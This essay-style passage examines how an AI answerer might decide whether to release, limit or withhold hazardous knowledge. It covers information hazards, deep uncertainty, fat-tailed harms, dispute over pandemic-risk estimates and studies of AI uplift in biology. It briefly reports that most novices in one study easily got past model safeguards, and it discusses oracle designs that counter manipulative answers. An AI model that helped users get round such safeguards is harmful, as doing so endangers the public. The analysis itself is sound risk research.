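# Decision rules for releasing dangerous knowledge when its risks cannot be measured

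## What does an AI decide when it answers a dangerous question?

Decision rules for dangerous knowledge are procedures for choosing what to do with a true answer that could do great good or help somebody cause a catastrophe, when nobody can say with any confidence how likely the catastrophe is. Nuclear physicists faced this problem in the 1930s, and biologists who study dangerous pathogens face it now. AI gives it a new form because one system may hold many such answers, and somebody or something has to decide what to do with each one.

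This section is about *answerers*, AI systems whose only output is answers to questions. Older writing calls them oracles. *Thinking inside the box* (2012), a paper on how to use and control such systems, describes an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions", and concludes that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but is still potentially dangerous. The more recent *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that the safest form of AI is strictly non-agentic, meaning roughly that it does not plan and act in pursuit of goals. Most AI products of 2026 also run programs and carry out tasks, so they are not pure answerers, but they still involve choices about whether to give an answer. The same rules apply whether the system or the people who run it make that choice.

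A machine that can only answer questions still influences the world, because people act on its answers. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) analyzes a system that is rewarded for correct answers and so has an incentive to give answers that make themselves true, such as a forecast of a bank run that starts the run. The proposed remedy is to let the toss of a weighted coin decide whether people read each answer. If they read it, the reward is zero; if nobody does, the machine scores 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) presents this design and another in which the machine can only choose from a limited set of permissible answers.

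These are remedies for manipulation. They do little about an answer that is simply correct, from a machine with no designs on anyone, where the trouble starts when a reader puts the answer to use. (A list of permissible answers would stop a weapon blueprint from getting out, but it would also stop most of what makes the machine worth asking.)

### Information hazards and release options

The usual name for this problem is *information hazard*, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or let someone cause it. The definition excludes harm from lies and mistakes. A few of the types Bostrom lists apply directly to answering questions. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of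 a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a well-prepared person who hears that fission could power a bomb can work out the rest alone. An attention hazard can arise even from published facts, because someone who wants to do harm has an enormous number of possible methods to consider, and pointing out the potent ones shortens the search.

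Leaving out the details does not make every dangerous answer safe, because confirming that something is possible may itself be hazardous. Refusing can also give information away. Bostrom observes that an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. A system that refuses only when it has found something dangerous therefore reveals to the questioner that there is something to find.

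None of this makes secrecy the default. Bostrom holds that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, and that ignorance is also dangerous, often more so than knowledge.

An AI can choose among four *release options* for each answer. Full release gives the answer to anyone who asks. Limited release gives it only to vetted defenders, people who work to protect others from the harm in question, such as software maintainers or vaccine developers. Delay holds the answer back for a time, which can be very useful when release is irreversible. Withholding gives it to nobody.

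Some biosecurity researchers also favor limited release. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue that existing security approaches in biology are poorly suited to hazardous information, drawing on disputes over mousepox, the H5N1 influenza virus and a botulinum toxin. They propose weighing how much a finding would help good and bad actors, then disclosing it in the way that most disadvantages the bad ones. They also want researchers to anticipate the hazard before doing the work. The equivalent for an AI would be to judge the question before computing the answer, since an answer stored on a disk can be stolen.

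### Every rule needs a forecast

To choose among these options, an AI has to judge what each would lead to. The economist Frank Knight (1921) wrote in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* that deliberate action involves a "twofold inference" about what the future would have been without us and what our action changes. For an AI answering a dangerous question, the first inference is largely about whether and when other people will find the same knowledge. The second is about who would read the answer, what they could do with it, and what would stop them.

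Current practice relies on the same kind of forecast. *SIGMA* (2026), a paper about aligning AI models with a written specification of how they should behave, includes instructions for the model to weigh how likely a request is to lead to harm, how severe and reversible the harm would be, how many people it would affect, and whether the model would be a direct or a distant cause. Another instruction, that the model should not treat itself as the last safeguard against misuse, also depends on predicting what other people's safeguards will catch.

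Decision theorists write such forecasts down as a table. The rows are the available options, and the columns are *states*. Each state is one complete way the facts that matter to the decision might be, and together the states make up the state space. Each cell holds the consequence of choosing that option in that state, which is called a *payoff* once it has a number for how good or bad it is. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, Helgeson (2018) illustrates this with roulette, where the options are bets and the states are the slots where the ball can land. Helgeson points out that the formal rules start from a finished table, so somebody must already have thought of every option worth considering and every contingency that matters.

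A rule that uses only the worst outcome needs no probabilities, but it still depends on the claim that this outcome is possible and that one option leads to it while another does not. A catastrophe left out of the table of options and outcomes has no effect on which option any rule selects.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

How much a person can know about the columns varies a great deal. Knight reserved the word *risk* for cases in which we know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with insurance. He used *uncertainty* for cases in which we do not know this, usually because the situation is so nearly unique that there are no similar instances to count.

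If an AI handles millions of routine questions about medicines or locks, its operators could in principle learn how often people misuse the answers, so they face something close to measurable risk. They have no such record for a question whose answer would be a new discovery, so there they face uncertainty.

Knight limited the importance of his own distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. He thought that a person facing a single case turns an opinion into something like odds and acts on it much as they would on a measured probability. He also doubted that a sensible person would treat any case as wholly isolated, since other gambles will come along and the errors will partly cancel. He made an exception for decisions that put one's whole fortune or life at stake. An answer that could cause a catastrophe is the same kind of exception, because nobody can count on later,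 luckier cases to make up for it.

*Deep uncertainty* is broader than Knight's uncertainty. RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* defines it as a situation in which experts or interested parties do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of how a system works, the probabilities to use in it, or how to value the outcomes. A decision maker therefore faces deep uncertainty when two camps of experts disagree, even if each is sure of its own figures. Later writers often trace the term to Lempert, Popper and Bankes, in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy.

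People judging a dangerous answer can disagree about the model of the risk, the probability of harm, and how to weigh harms against benefits, all at once. They disagree about the model when some think would-be attackers lack knowledge and others think they have the knowledge but lack skill and materials. People who share a model may still differ by orders of magnitude on the probability. Those who agree on both may still disagree about how many cured patients would justify a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic.

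### Fat tails and ruin

Some of the difficulty lies in how the harm is distributed. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) contrast body weight with wealth in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. No adult weighs as much as ten average adults, so one more person hardly changes the total weight of a crowd. But one person can own more than the poorest two billion people combined. Wealth has a *fat tail*, meaning that the probability of extreme values falls so slowly that they can dominate the average. When harm has a fat tail, one event may cause most of the damage over a long period.

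Records covering 2,500 years have not been enough to settle whether deaths from epidemics follow a fat-tailed distribution. Cirillo and Taleb, in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020), studied these deaths and found a tail so fat that the theoretical average is infinite unless the number of victims is capped. A reply in the same year, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), reanalysed the same 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens to COVID-19. It reported that a fat-tailed distribution fits the data, but that a truncated log-normal distribution, which is not fat-tailed in this sense, could explain them equally well.

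Rare events determine the average of a fat-tailed quantity, and they take a very long time to turn up. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) mentions power laws (a common family of fat-tailed distributions) in which 92 percent of observations fall below the true mean. Most samples from such a distribution therefore look reassuring. An answerer's long history of harmless answers is weak evidence of safety for the same reason, since we would expect to see one whether or not the tail is fat.

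*Ruin*, which is distinct from fat tails, means harm that is irreversible and wide enough to end the possibility of recovery. Taleb and colleagues give the examples of a gambler who has lost everything and cannot return to the game, and of a species that has gone extinct. Ruin can happen without fat tails, since the gambler may have been betting on plain coin tosses, and a stock market can have very fat tails and still recover from its crashes. The combination makes a dangerous answer hard to judge, because the worst outcomes may dominate the average and nobody could correct the estimate after the worst of them.

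### Why knowledge is an unusual thing to decide about

A product is a poor model for an answer, because regulators can order a bad drug off the shelves after approving it, but an AI cannot take back what it has told someone. Thomas Jefferson wrote to Isaac McPherson in August 1813 that once someone divulges an idea, it forces itself into everyone's possession, and the person who receives it "cannot dispossess himself of it". He added that the giver loses nothing by sharing it, just as a candle loses nothing by lighting another. Jefferson was writing about property and was glad that ideas spread this way, but it is a danger when the idea can be used as a weapon.

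Because knowledge can be copied without loss, its most careless holder can release it no matter how careful the others are. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, an article on risky research in biology, points out that a single well-meaning scientist can irretrievably release a technological hazard. The article deliberately omits citations when it discusses such hazards, because each reference to a public hazard makes the details a little easier to find. Limited release carries the same risk, since each additional defender who is given the knowledge can help but might also leak it.

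However, somebody else is likely to find the answer anyway. The sociologist Robert Merton made the strongest form of this claim in 1961. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, he held that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning that more than one person could make them independently, and that a discovery made only once needs explaining. Many of Henry Cavendish's results remained unknown after his death, and other scientists made the same discoveries without them. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) searched more than 40 million journal articles for papers that independently displaced the same earlier reference, and treated these as functionally equivalent discoveries. It found that breakthroughs tend to come as multiples.

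It is less clear how far to rely on this evidence. Clancy argues in *How common is independent discovery?* that the famous lists of twin discoveries show that they happen but not how often, because nobody compiled the lists from a full survey of ideas. That objection doesn't apply to the citation study, but papers that play the same role in later citations need not have appeared at nearly the same time, and the interval is what matters to an AI deciding whether to answer. If rivals are three months behind, withholding an answer delays its discovery by only three months, whereas a delay of thirty years is close to safety. An AI far ahead of human researchers may well have some answers that they would take decades to find, though any comparable machine elsewhere would shorten the delay.

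### The worked case

The rules give different answers even in a small table. Suppose an answerer has found a weakness in something many people depend on, as AI models did with cryptographic schemes in 2026. It does not know which of three states it is in. In the *harmless* state, the answer is useful and nobody can do much damage with it. In the *race* state, other people will soon find the weakness too, and defenders need to know about it first. In the *catastrophe* state, the answer gives someone the missing information they need to cause a disaster, and nobody else will supply it.

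| Option | Harmless | Race | Catastrophe |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Full release | 100 | 40 | −10,000 |
| Limited release | 60 | 80 | −350 |
| Withholding | 0 | −300 | 0 |

All nine figures are invented, only to show how the rules differ. Zero means the world goes on as if nobody had asked the question, and 100 is the good that a valuable answer does when everyone can use it.

In the harmless column, full release scores the whole 100. Limited release scores 60, because the defenders benefit but students, small firms and researchers outside the vetted group do not. Withholding scores 0, since it brings no benefit and does no harm.

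In the race column, limited release scores highest, at 80, because defenders repair most of the weakness before anyone hostile learns of it. Full release scores 40. It still does some good, but attackers read the answer on the same day as defenders, and some get in before the repairs.

Withholding leads to a loss of 300 here, even though the answerer does nothing, because somebody else, perhaps somebody hostile, is about to find the weakness. The defenders, who could have had a head start, then meet the attack unprepared. The 300 is the damage from that attack, most of which a warning would have prevented.

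One can object that the answerer did not do that damage. The specification in *SIGMA* gives this objection some weight by separating proximate from distal causes, but the table counts outcomes regardless of who causes them. Someone who holds an AI responsible for what it discloses, but hardly at all for what it withholds, would put a figure much closer to zero in that cell, and this change alone would alter what some of the rules recommend.

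In the catastrophe column, full release scores −10,000, a loss a hundred times as large as the benefit of a good answer. This score represents ruin or something close to it. Taleb and colleagues would object to any finite number here because they treat ruin as an effectively infinite loss, but a finite number can be used in every rule's calculation. Withholding scores 0 because the disaster cannot happen without the answer.

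The −350 for limited release is the figure most open to argument. The worked case assumes that part of the answer leaks from the vetted group, late and after the defenders have begun to prepare, so the harm is grave but people recover from it, and the loss stops at 350. A 3.5 percent chance of a complete leak, with the full loss of 10,000, would also average −350. The worst outcome of limited release would then be as bad as that of full release, but any rule based on worst outcomes would fail to account for this if it were applied only to the average.

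The table has no row for delay, because it describes a single moment. It also has no column for the worst combination, in which others will soon find the answer and no defence against it exists, so withholding the answer only postpones the disaster. Finally, it lacks a *residual state*, a catch-all for possibilities that nobody has listed.

The rules disagree even in this reduced form. Expected value, which multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, can favour any of the three options, depending on the probabilities used. Maximin picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which here is withholding. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best choice in hindsight is smallest, which here is giving the answer only to the defenders. If the rule is to get an acceptable result in as many futures as possible, the choice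 depends on what counts as acceptable. The choice between limited release and withholding is also close. Changing one particular cell by 60 points would reverse the maximin result, and changing a different cell by the same amount would reverse the minimax regret result.

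## How well can the chance of catastrophe be estimated?

In the worked case, expected value can favour any of the three options, depending on how likely the catastrophe state is. Researchers have estimated the chance of several man-made catastrophes, and their attempts show which parts of such an estimate rest on evidence and which parts they had to make up. The common objection that expected value is useless because nobody can know this probability is therefore only partly right.

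### Two estimates for the same viruses

In 2014 the US government paused new funding for experiments that make influenza viruses spread more easily between mammals. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) estimated the chance that a laboratory accident in this work would start a pandemic. US laboratories at biosafety level 3, a high level of containment, had reported 4 accidental infections in 2,044 laboratory-years of work, or about 0.2 percent per laboratory-year. In models, one infected worker had a 5 to 60 percent chance of setting off worldwide spread. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 percent chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year.

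Past influenza pandemics infected 24 to 38 percent of the world's population, and Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that between 1 and 60 percent of those infected would die. They calculated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory does this work. This is an average over a great many years, and nobody would die in all but a very few of them, when millions would.

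They offered the calculation as an illustration and listed reasons it might be too high or too low. Many of these laboratories exceed the standard precautions, and a virus that spreads between ferrets may not spread between people. But the accident rate came from US laboratories, and other countries may have laxer rules.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who runs such experiments, started from the same accident records and reached a far lower estimate. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), he calculated that in his own laboratory, where ten people had access, an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. That is at most 3 in 100 billion per laboratory-year. The two estimates differ by a factor of 30 to 40 million, whether we compare their high ends or their low ends.

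The whole gap comes from seven adjustments, which Fouchier multiplied together:

| Adjustment | Cuts the risk by a factor of | Grounds |
|---|---:|---|
| Count only viral infections, per person with access | about 14 | None of the reported infections involved a virus |
| Sealed cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination of staff | about 3 | 65 percent efficacy in healthy adults |
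| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | 5 | 80 percent efficacy |
| Treated workers shed less virus | 100 | Assumption, informed by clinical studies |
| Quarantine | 100 | At most one contact instead of about 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | 2 | It spreads less well than seasonal flu, even in ferrets |

Three round numbers, the 10 and the two 100s, account for five of the orders of magnitude. Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015), in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, called the 10 arbitrary and objected that no data supported the 100 for quarantine. For the reduction in shedding, they thought clinical evidence supported a factor of 5 to 8. They also disputed the first row. If an event has not been seen in *n* years, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 divided by *n*. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15 percent, not far below the 0.2 percent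 Fouchier was trying to improve on.

Their objection about human error is more serious because it affects several rows at once. Drugs and quarantine help only if somebody notices the exposure. Fouchier estimates that they reduce the risk by factors of 5 and 100, or 500 together. But if one exposure in twenty goes unnoticed, they cannot reduce it by more than a factor of 20, even if both work perfectly. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had three incidents in which staff took dangerous material out of high containment, believing it was harmless or did not contain the dangerous virus. The cabinets and vaccinations in the original laboratory did not protect people in the laboratory that received the material.

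I don't think this dispute shows that the probability is unknowable. Both sides could identify exactly where they disagreed, and better accident reporting would have narrowed several of those disagreements. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* reports that a later, much more detailed assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002 to 0.1 percent a year. Even if the low end of that range were divided among a hundred laboratories, each would carry thousands of times the risk that Fouchier calculated for his own.

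These are all estimates of accidents, though. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of the same experiments, notes that deliberate misuse is especially hard to estimate, partly because nobody can predict what malevolent people will do. Most of the danger in an answerer's reply comes from deliberate misuse.

### The chance that the estimate itself is wrong

Lipsitch and Inglesby ended their reply by arguing that a figure as low as Fouchier's needs a correction for the chance that the reasoning behind it is mistaken. The correction comes from Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument in a safety report is sound. The report gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The person deciding needs P(X), which is:

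P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Suppose an argument implies a catastrophe risk of one in a million, but there is a one in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk is 1 percent. The case where the argument is right adds just under 1 in a million to the total risk. The case where it is wrong adds 0.001 × 0.01, or 10 in a million, so the total is about 11 in a million. Because nearly all of this comes from the possibility of error, refining the estimate within the same argument hardly helps. Lowering that estimate from one in a million to one in a billion would only reduce the total from about 11 to 10 in a million.

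Fouchier's estimate changes far more. If it has the same one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the risk in that case is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest figure of one in 10,000, the corrected risk is about one in 10 million per laboratory-year. That is over 3,000 times Fouchier's figure, but still only a thousandth of his critics' lowest figure.

A 1-in-1,000 chance that an argument is flawed is a modest assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model which suggests that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 percent of biomedical papers if all of them received the scrutiny that the top journals get, and many flawed papers are never retracted. An argument can fail through its background theory, through the model that applies the theory to the case, or through its arithmetic. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the model failed. The bomb's designers understood the physics but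 left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

The virus dispute also seems to contain an arithmetic error. Lipsitch and Inglesby gave 2 million as the lowest death toll from a pandemic, but their lowest inputs (24 percent of 7 billion people infected, 1 percent of them dying) multiply to about 17 million. Their expected toll of 2,000 deaths per laboratory-year is consistent with the larger figure. *Gain-of-Function Research* later repeated the 2 million figure.

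*Probing the Improbable* uses particle physics as its main test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York started up, physicists calculated that its chance of destroying the Earth through an exotic form of matter was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Their argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3 percent chance of being flawed, which is far higher than the risk it calculated. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed an actual flaw. The safety case relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but people could only find themselves on a planet that had survived, whatever the risk.

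When they repaired the argument, however, the bound came out even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. A flawed argument can therefore have a true conclusion, and P(X|not A) may be tiny, but it may also be large. Ord and colleagues concede that for the Large Hadron Collider "we really have very little idea" what value it should have. In the example above, raising it from 1 to 10 percent raises the total from 11 to about 101 in a million. The correction is therefore useful for exposing false confidence. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist, in a talk, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the same machine at less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The correction is much less useful for producing a better estimate, because the term that dominates the result usually has the least evidence behind it.

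Ord and colleagues argue that an unknown error could just as well make the true risk lower as higher when the estimate is a middling probability, but that when the estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. They also argue that correcting for such errors would not forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe, but not dropping it is just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This argument is harder to apply to an answer that describes a weapon, because only giving the answer has an obvious route to harm.

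A second argument that does not depend on the first does shrink the error term. The case that black holes made at the Large Hadron Collider would be safe had three layers. Several theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they did not decay, they should keep their electric charge, and then cosmic rays would already have produced dangerous ones. If that argument also failed, the long lives of dense stars limit how fast a black hole could grow. An answerer could do the same by having separate teams or models assess a question by different methods, although models that share training data would probably share mistakes.

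### How much does AI help?

There are records of laboratory accidents, but no comparable record of catastrophes caused by an AI's answers. Researchers therefore measure something that would come before such a catastrophe, called *uplift*, which is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they already had.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in a working laboratory. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together model the production of a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, compared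 with five (6.6 percent) in the internet-only group.

With so few successes, the comparison could have missed a real effect. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

A result that is not statistically significant does not establish safety. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) recommend deciding beforehand how large an effect would be worrying, such as a fivefold improvement, and then testing whether the data rule it out. They found that most existing studies, including those by AI companies, are too small or lack a proper comparison group. In the laboratory trial, the plausible range for the improvement stops well short of fivefold, which is decent evidence that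 mid-2025 models did not multiply a novice's chances on such tasks by that much.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and found that the AI had often given them wrong advice. Many people had attributed the result to a lack of *tacit knowledge*, the skill that comes only from practice. The reanalysis also found that the 2026 models give more accurate advice. If wrong advice contributed to the result, better models remove part of the barrier.

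In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of computer-based biology questions and design tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that experts had taken, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The AI models alone often did better than the novices using them. Almost 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards to obtain sensitive information.

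There is much less evidence on how far AI helps people who are already skilled, and they are closer to being able to do harm. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that experts from neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge, while specialists gain speed and help with troubleshooting. It cites a test on which the best model answered 43.8 percent of specialized virology questions correctly, while virologists working within their own areas answered 22.1 percent correctly. The test compared AI with experts and did not measure what experts can do with AI.

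AI developers also run trials before releasing a model. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes one that compared novices using the company's new model with novices using Kimi K3, a model from another company. This comparison is sensible for a release decision because it measures what the new model adds to what people can already get. But the trial was small and involved no laboratory work, and its result was not statistically significant.

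### Asking forecasters

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe from uplift requires judging how many people want to cause one, what else they would need, and who might stop them. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarizes a 2025 study in which the institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. They estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test.

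The institute also asked about safeguards. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 percent if AI let half of all non-experts make a live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4 percent if AI models were also protected against being tricked into helping and companies that sell synthetic DNA were legally required to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the two measures would remove about nine-tenths of the risk added by AI.

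Most of the forecasters expected AI to reach the virologists' level on that test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. A year later the forecasters erred in the other direction. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026), the institute asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The median forecast was that 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks, about five times the true figure. Virologists were the least accurate, at 40 percent, and generalists with a strong forecasting record were the closest, at 16 percent. Forecasters underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated its help in the laboratory, so shifting all their estimates up or down would not correct them.

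The same 77 people gave a median of 0.3 percent for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, under a slightly broader definition that also counted a trillion dollars of damage. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold spread. After they saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts, the range narrowed considerably and the median fell to 0.2 percent. Their forecasts may have become more accurate or only more alike. We could not tell which from a single year without an outbreak, because forecasts of 1 percent and 0.005 percent both make such a year very likely.

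The median was also 0.3 percent again, which is odd because AI had by then met the condition that was expected to raise the risk to 1.5 percent. The two groups and questions differed, so the results don't strictly contradict each other, but they suggest treating forecasts of what the risk will be if AI gains a certain ability as rough indications.

### What a rough number is good for

Some parts of the problem allow useful estimates. Where there are accident records, estimates are often within an order of magnitude or two of the true value. People can rank risks more reliably than they can estimate their size. The forecasters who disagreed 200-fold about the chance of an outbreak still broadly agreed that it would rise if a future trial found more uplift. A safeguard's effect is easier to estimate than the total risk, provided that somebody has measured it and the safeguard does not fail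 together with the others. Fouchier's figures for vaccines and drugs were based on trials, but his figure for sealed cabinets was not.

Extreme events with no track record are harder to estimate. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts and found no consensus on the best way to model such risks from AI. Nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and give each a probability, but nobody can write a full list for a general-purpose AI because it works in open-ended settings. The difficulty is greatest when an AI's answer would be a new discovery. If the harm has a fat tail, the missing cases may be the ones that most affect the average.

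People usually reply that a rough number is better than none. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI risk with the engineers' warnings before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, and argues that there is no alternative to imprecise and contested probabilities "whenever a choice cannot be avoided". Anyone asked for dangerous knowledge faces such a choice, because withholding it is one of the options. An operator who withholds it without putting a number on the risk has acted as though the risk were large enough to outweigh the benefit.

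I think the reply is right about ranges but wrong about single figures. Someone who believed "once in 33 billion years" would have been worse off than someone with no number, because the figure would have ended the discussion. A range from 0.005 to 1 percent reflects how little people know, and it can still settle a decision if the same option is best at both ends. If the best option changes somewhere within the range, the estimate at least shows which probability the choice depends on.

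## What does expected value recommend when the tail is fat?

Calculating expected value requires a probability for every state. In the worked case, suppose the probability is 0.9 for the harmless state, p for the catastrophe state, and 0.1 − p for the race state. Experts can disagree about a number like p by orders of magnitude, as the dispute over the flu viruses showed, so it helps to leave p as a variable for now.

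Full release then scores 0.9 × 100, plus (0.1 − p) × 40, minus 10,000p. The same sum for each option gives:

| Option | Expected value |
|---|---:|
| Full release | 94 − 10,040p |
| Limited release | 62 − 430p |
| Withholding | −30 + 300p |

### Break-even probabilities

If catastrophe is impossible (p = 0), full release scores 32 points more than limited release. As p rises, the score for full release falls much faster, and the two scores are equal when 9,610p = 32, or p is about 1 in 300. Expected value favours telling everyone if p is below this break-even probability and telling only the defenders if it is above.

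The operator then needs to know only whether p is above or below that figure. If the estimate of p were as vague as the forecasts of a large outbreak, which range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100, the operator could not rule out either option.

Withholding is never the best option with these probabilities. It would overtake limited release at a p of 0.126, but p cannot exceed 0.1 because the harmless state has probability 0.9. Withholding would be best only if catastrophe were more likely, for example if its chance were above about 15 percent and there were no prospect of a race. If the operator had no trustworthy group of defenders and had to choose between full release and withholding, full release would be better up to a p of about 1 in 83. Having limited release as a good alternative therefore makes full release harder to justify.

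The threshold also depends on how bad the catastrophe is. If the loss were 100,000 instead of 10,000, expected value would favor full release only when p is below about 1 in 3,100. The threshold is roughly 32 divided by the loss, so misjudging the severity by a factor of ten matters as much as misjudging the probability by a factor of ten.

That calculation leaves the −350 for limited release unchanged. But if −350 represents a 3.5 percent chance of a complete leak, a catastrophe ten times worse changes it to −3,500. The threshold for full release hardly changes, but withholding is now better than limited release once p exceeds about 1 in 42, or about 1 in 385 if the catastrophe is a hundred times worse. So expected value can favor withholding if the possible loss is large enough and the defenders might leak.

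### One exponent can decide the choice

The −10,000 is an average, since catastrophes come in many sizes, and a fat tail makes this average very hard to estimate. Suppose the chance that harm, measured in deaths for example, exceeds x is x to the power −a, for any x of at least 1. A smaller a means a fatter tail. Harm exceeds 1,000 in one case in a million when a = 2, one in a thousand when a = 1, and about one in 32 when a = 0.5.

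Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so we cap the harm at 8 billion. The average harm is then 1 plus the area under the curve x^(−a) from 1 to the cap. The table gives this average for the full cap and two lower ones, counting any larger disaster as equal to the cap.

| Cap on harm | a = 2 | a = 1 | a = 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 2 | 8 | 62 |
| 1 million | 2 | 15 | 2,000 |
| 8 billion | 2 | 24 | 179,000 |

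With a = 2, disasters above 1,000 deaths make no visible difference to the average. With a = 0.5, the average keeps growing as the cap rises, and over 99 percent of it comes from the one case in a thousand that kills more than a million people.

Suppose the person who wrote −10,000 in the worked case had assumed that a was 2. If a is actually 1, the average loss is 12 times as large, and expected value favors full release only if p is below about 1 in 3,700. If a is 0.5, that threshold drops to about 1 in 28 million.

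Records seldom settle which exponent is right. If harm followed a single power law from the smallest incidents to the largest, a few hundred small incidents would be enough to estimate the exponent *a*. But the largest disasters may follow a different pattern, and there are few or none to check. For example, Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, fitted a fat-tailed curve and a thin-tailed curve to estimates of how far the planet would eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubled. Both curves match the two points used to fit them, a 50 percent chance of at least 3°C and a 15 percent chance of at least 4.5°C. For 10°C or more, the range that matters most, the fat-tailed curve gives 1.4 percent, which is 20,000 times the thin-tailed curve's 7 in 10 million.

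Someone who doesn't know the value of a cannot simply use a middling one. A person who is 99 percent sure that a is 2, and gives the other 1 percent to a = 0.5, should expect an average harm of about 1,800, rather than the 2 they would expect if they were certain. The fattest tail that a person takes seriously dominates the average even if they think it unlikely. Weitzman compares this to fire insurance. If two equally credible advisers disagree about whether a homeowner needs full cover, the homeowner shouldn't toss a coin, because wrongly going without it costs far more than wrongly buying it.

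### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Uncertainty about the size of a risk can fatten a tail that would otherwise be thin. The economist Martin Weitzman built his *dismal theorem* on this effect in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His main example is global warming, but the mathematics applies to any catastrophe whose scale people must infer from limited experience.

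The argument starts with C, people's future consumption after subtracting any damage, measured on a scale where consumption today is 1. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people when they are poorer, and how much more depends on their *risk aversion*. Weitzman takes 2 as a plausible value, which means that halving someone's consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much to them.

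Next, suppose that the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose spread we know. This distribution has thin tails. Conte and Kelly (2021) note that a value more than three standard deviations above the average occurs only 0.13 percent of the time. Terrible outcomes are so improbable that the expected loss stays finite, and the usual formulas of economics work.

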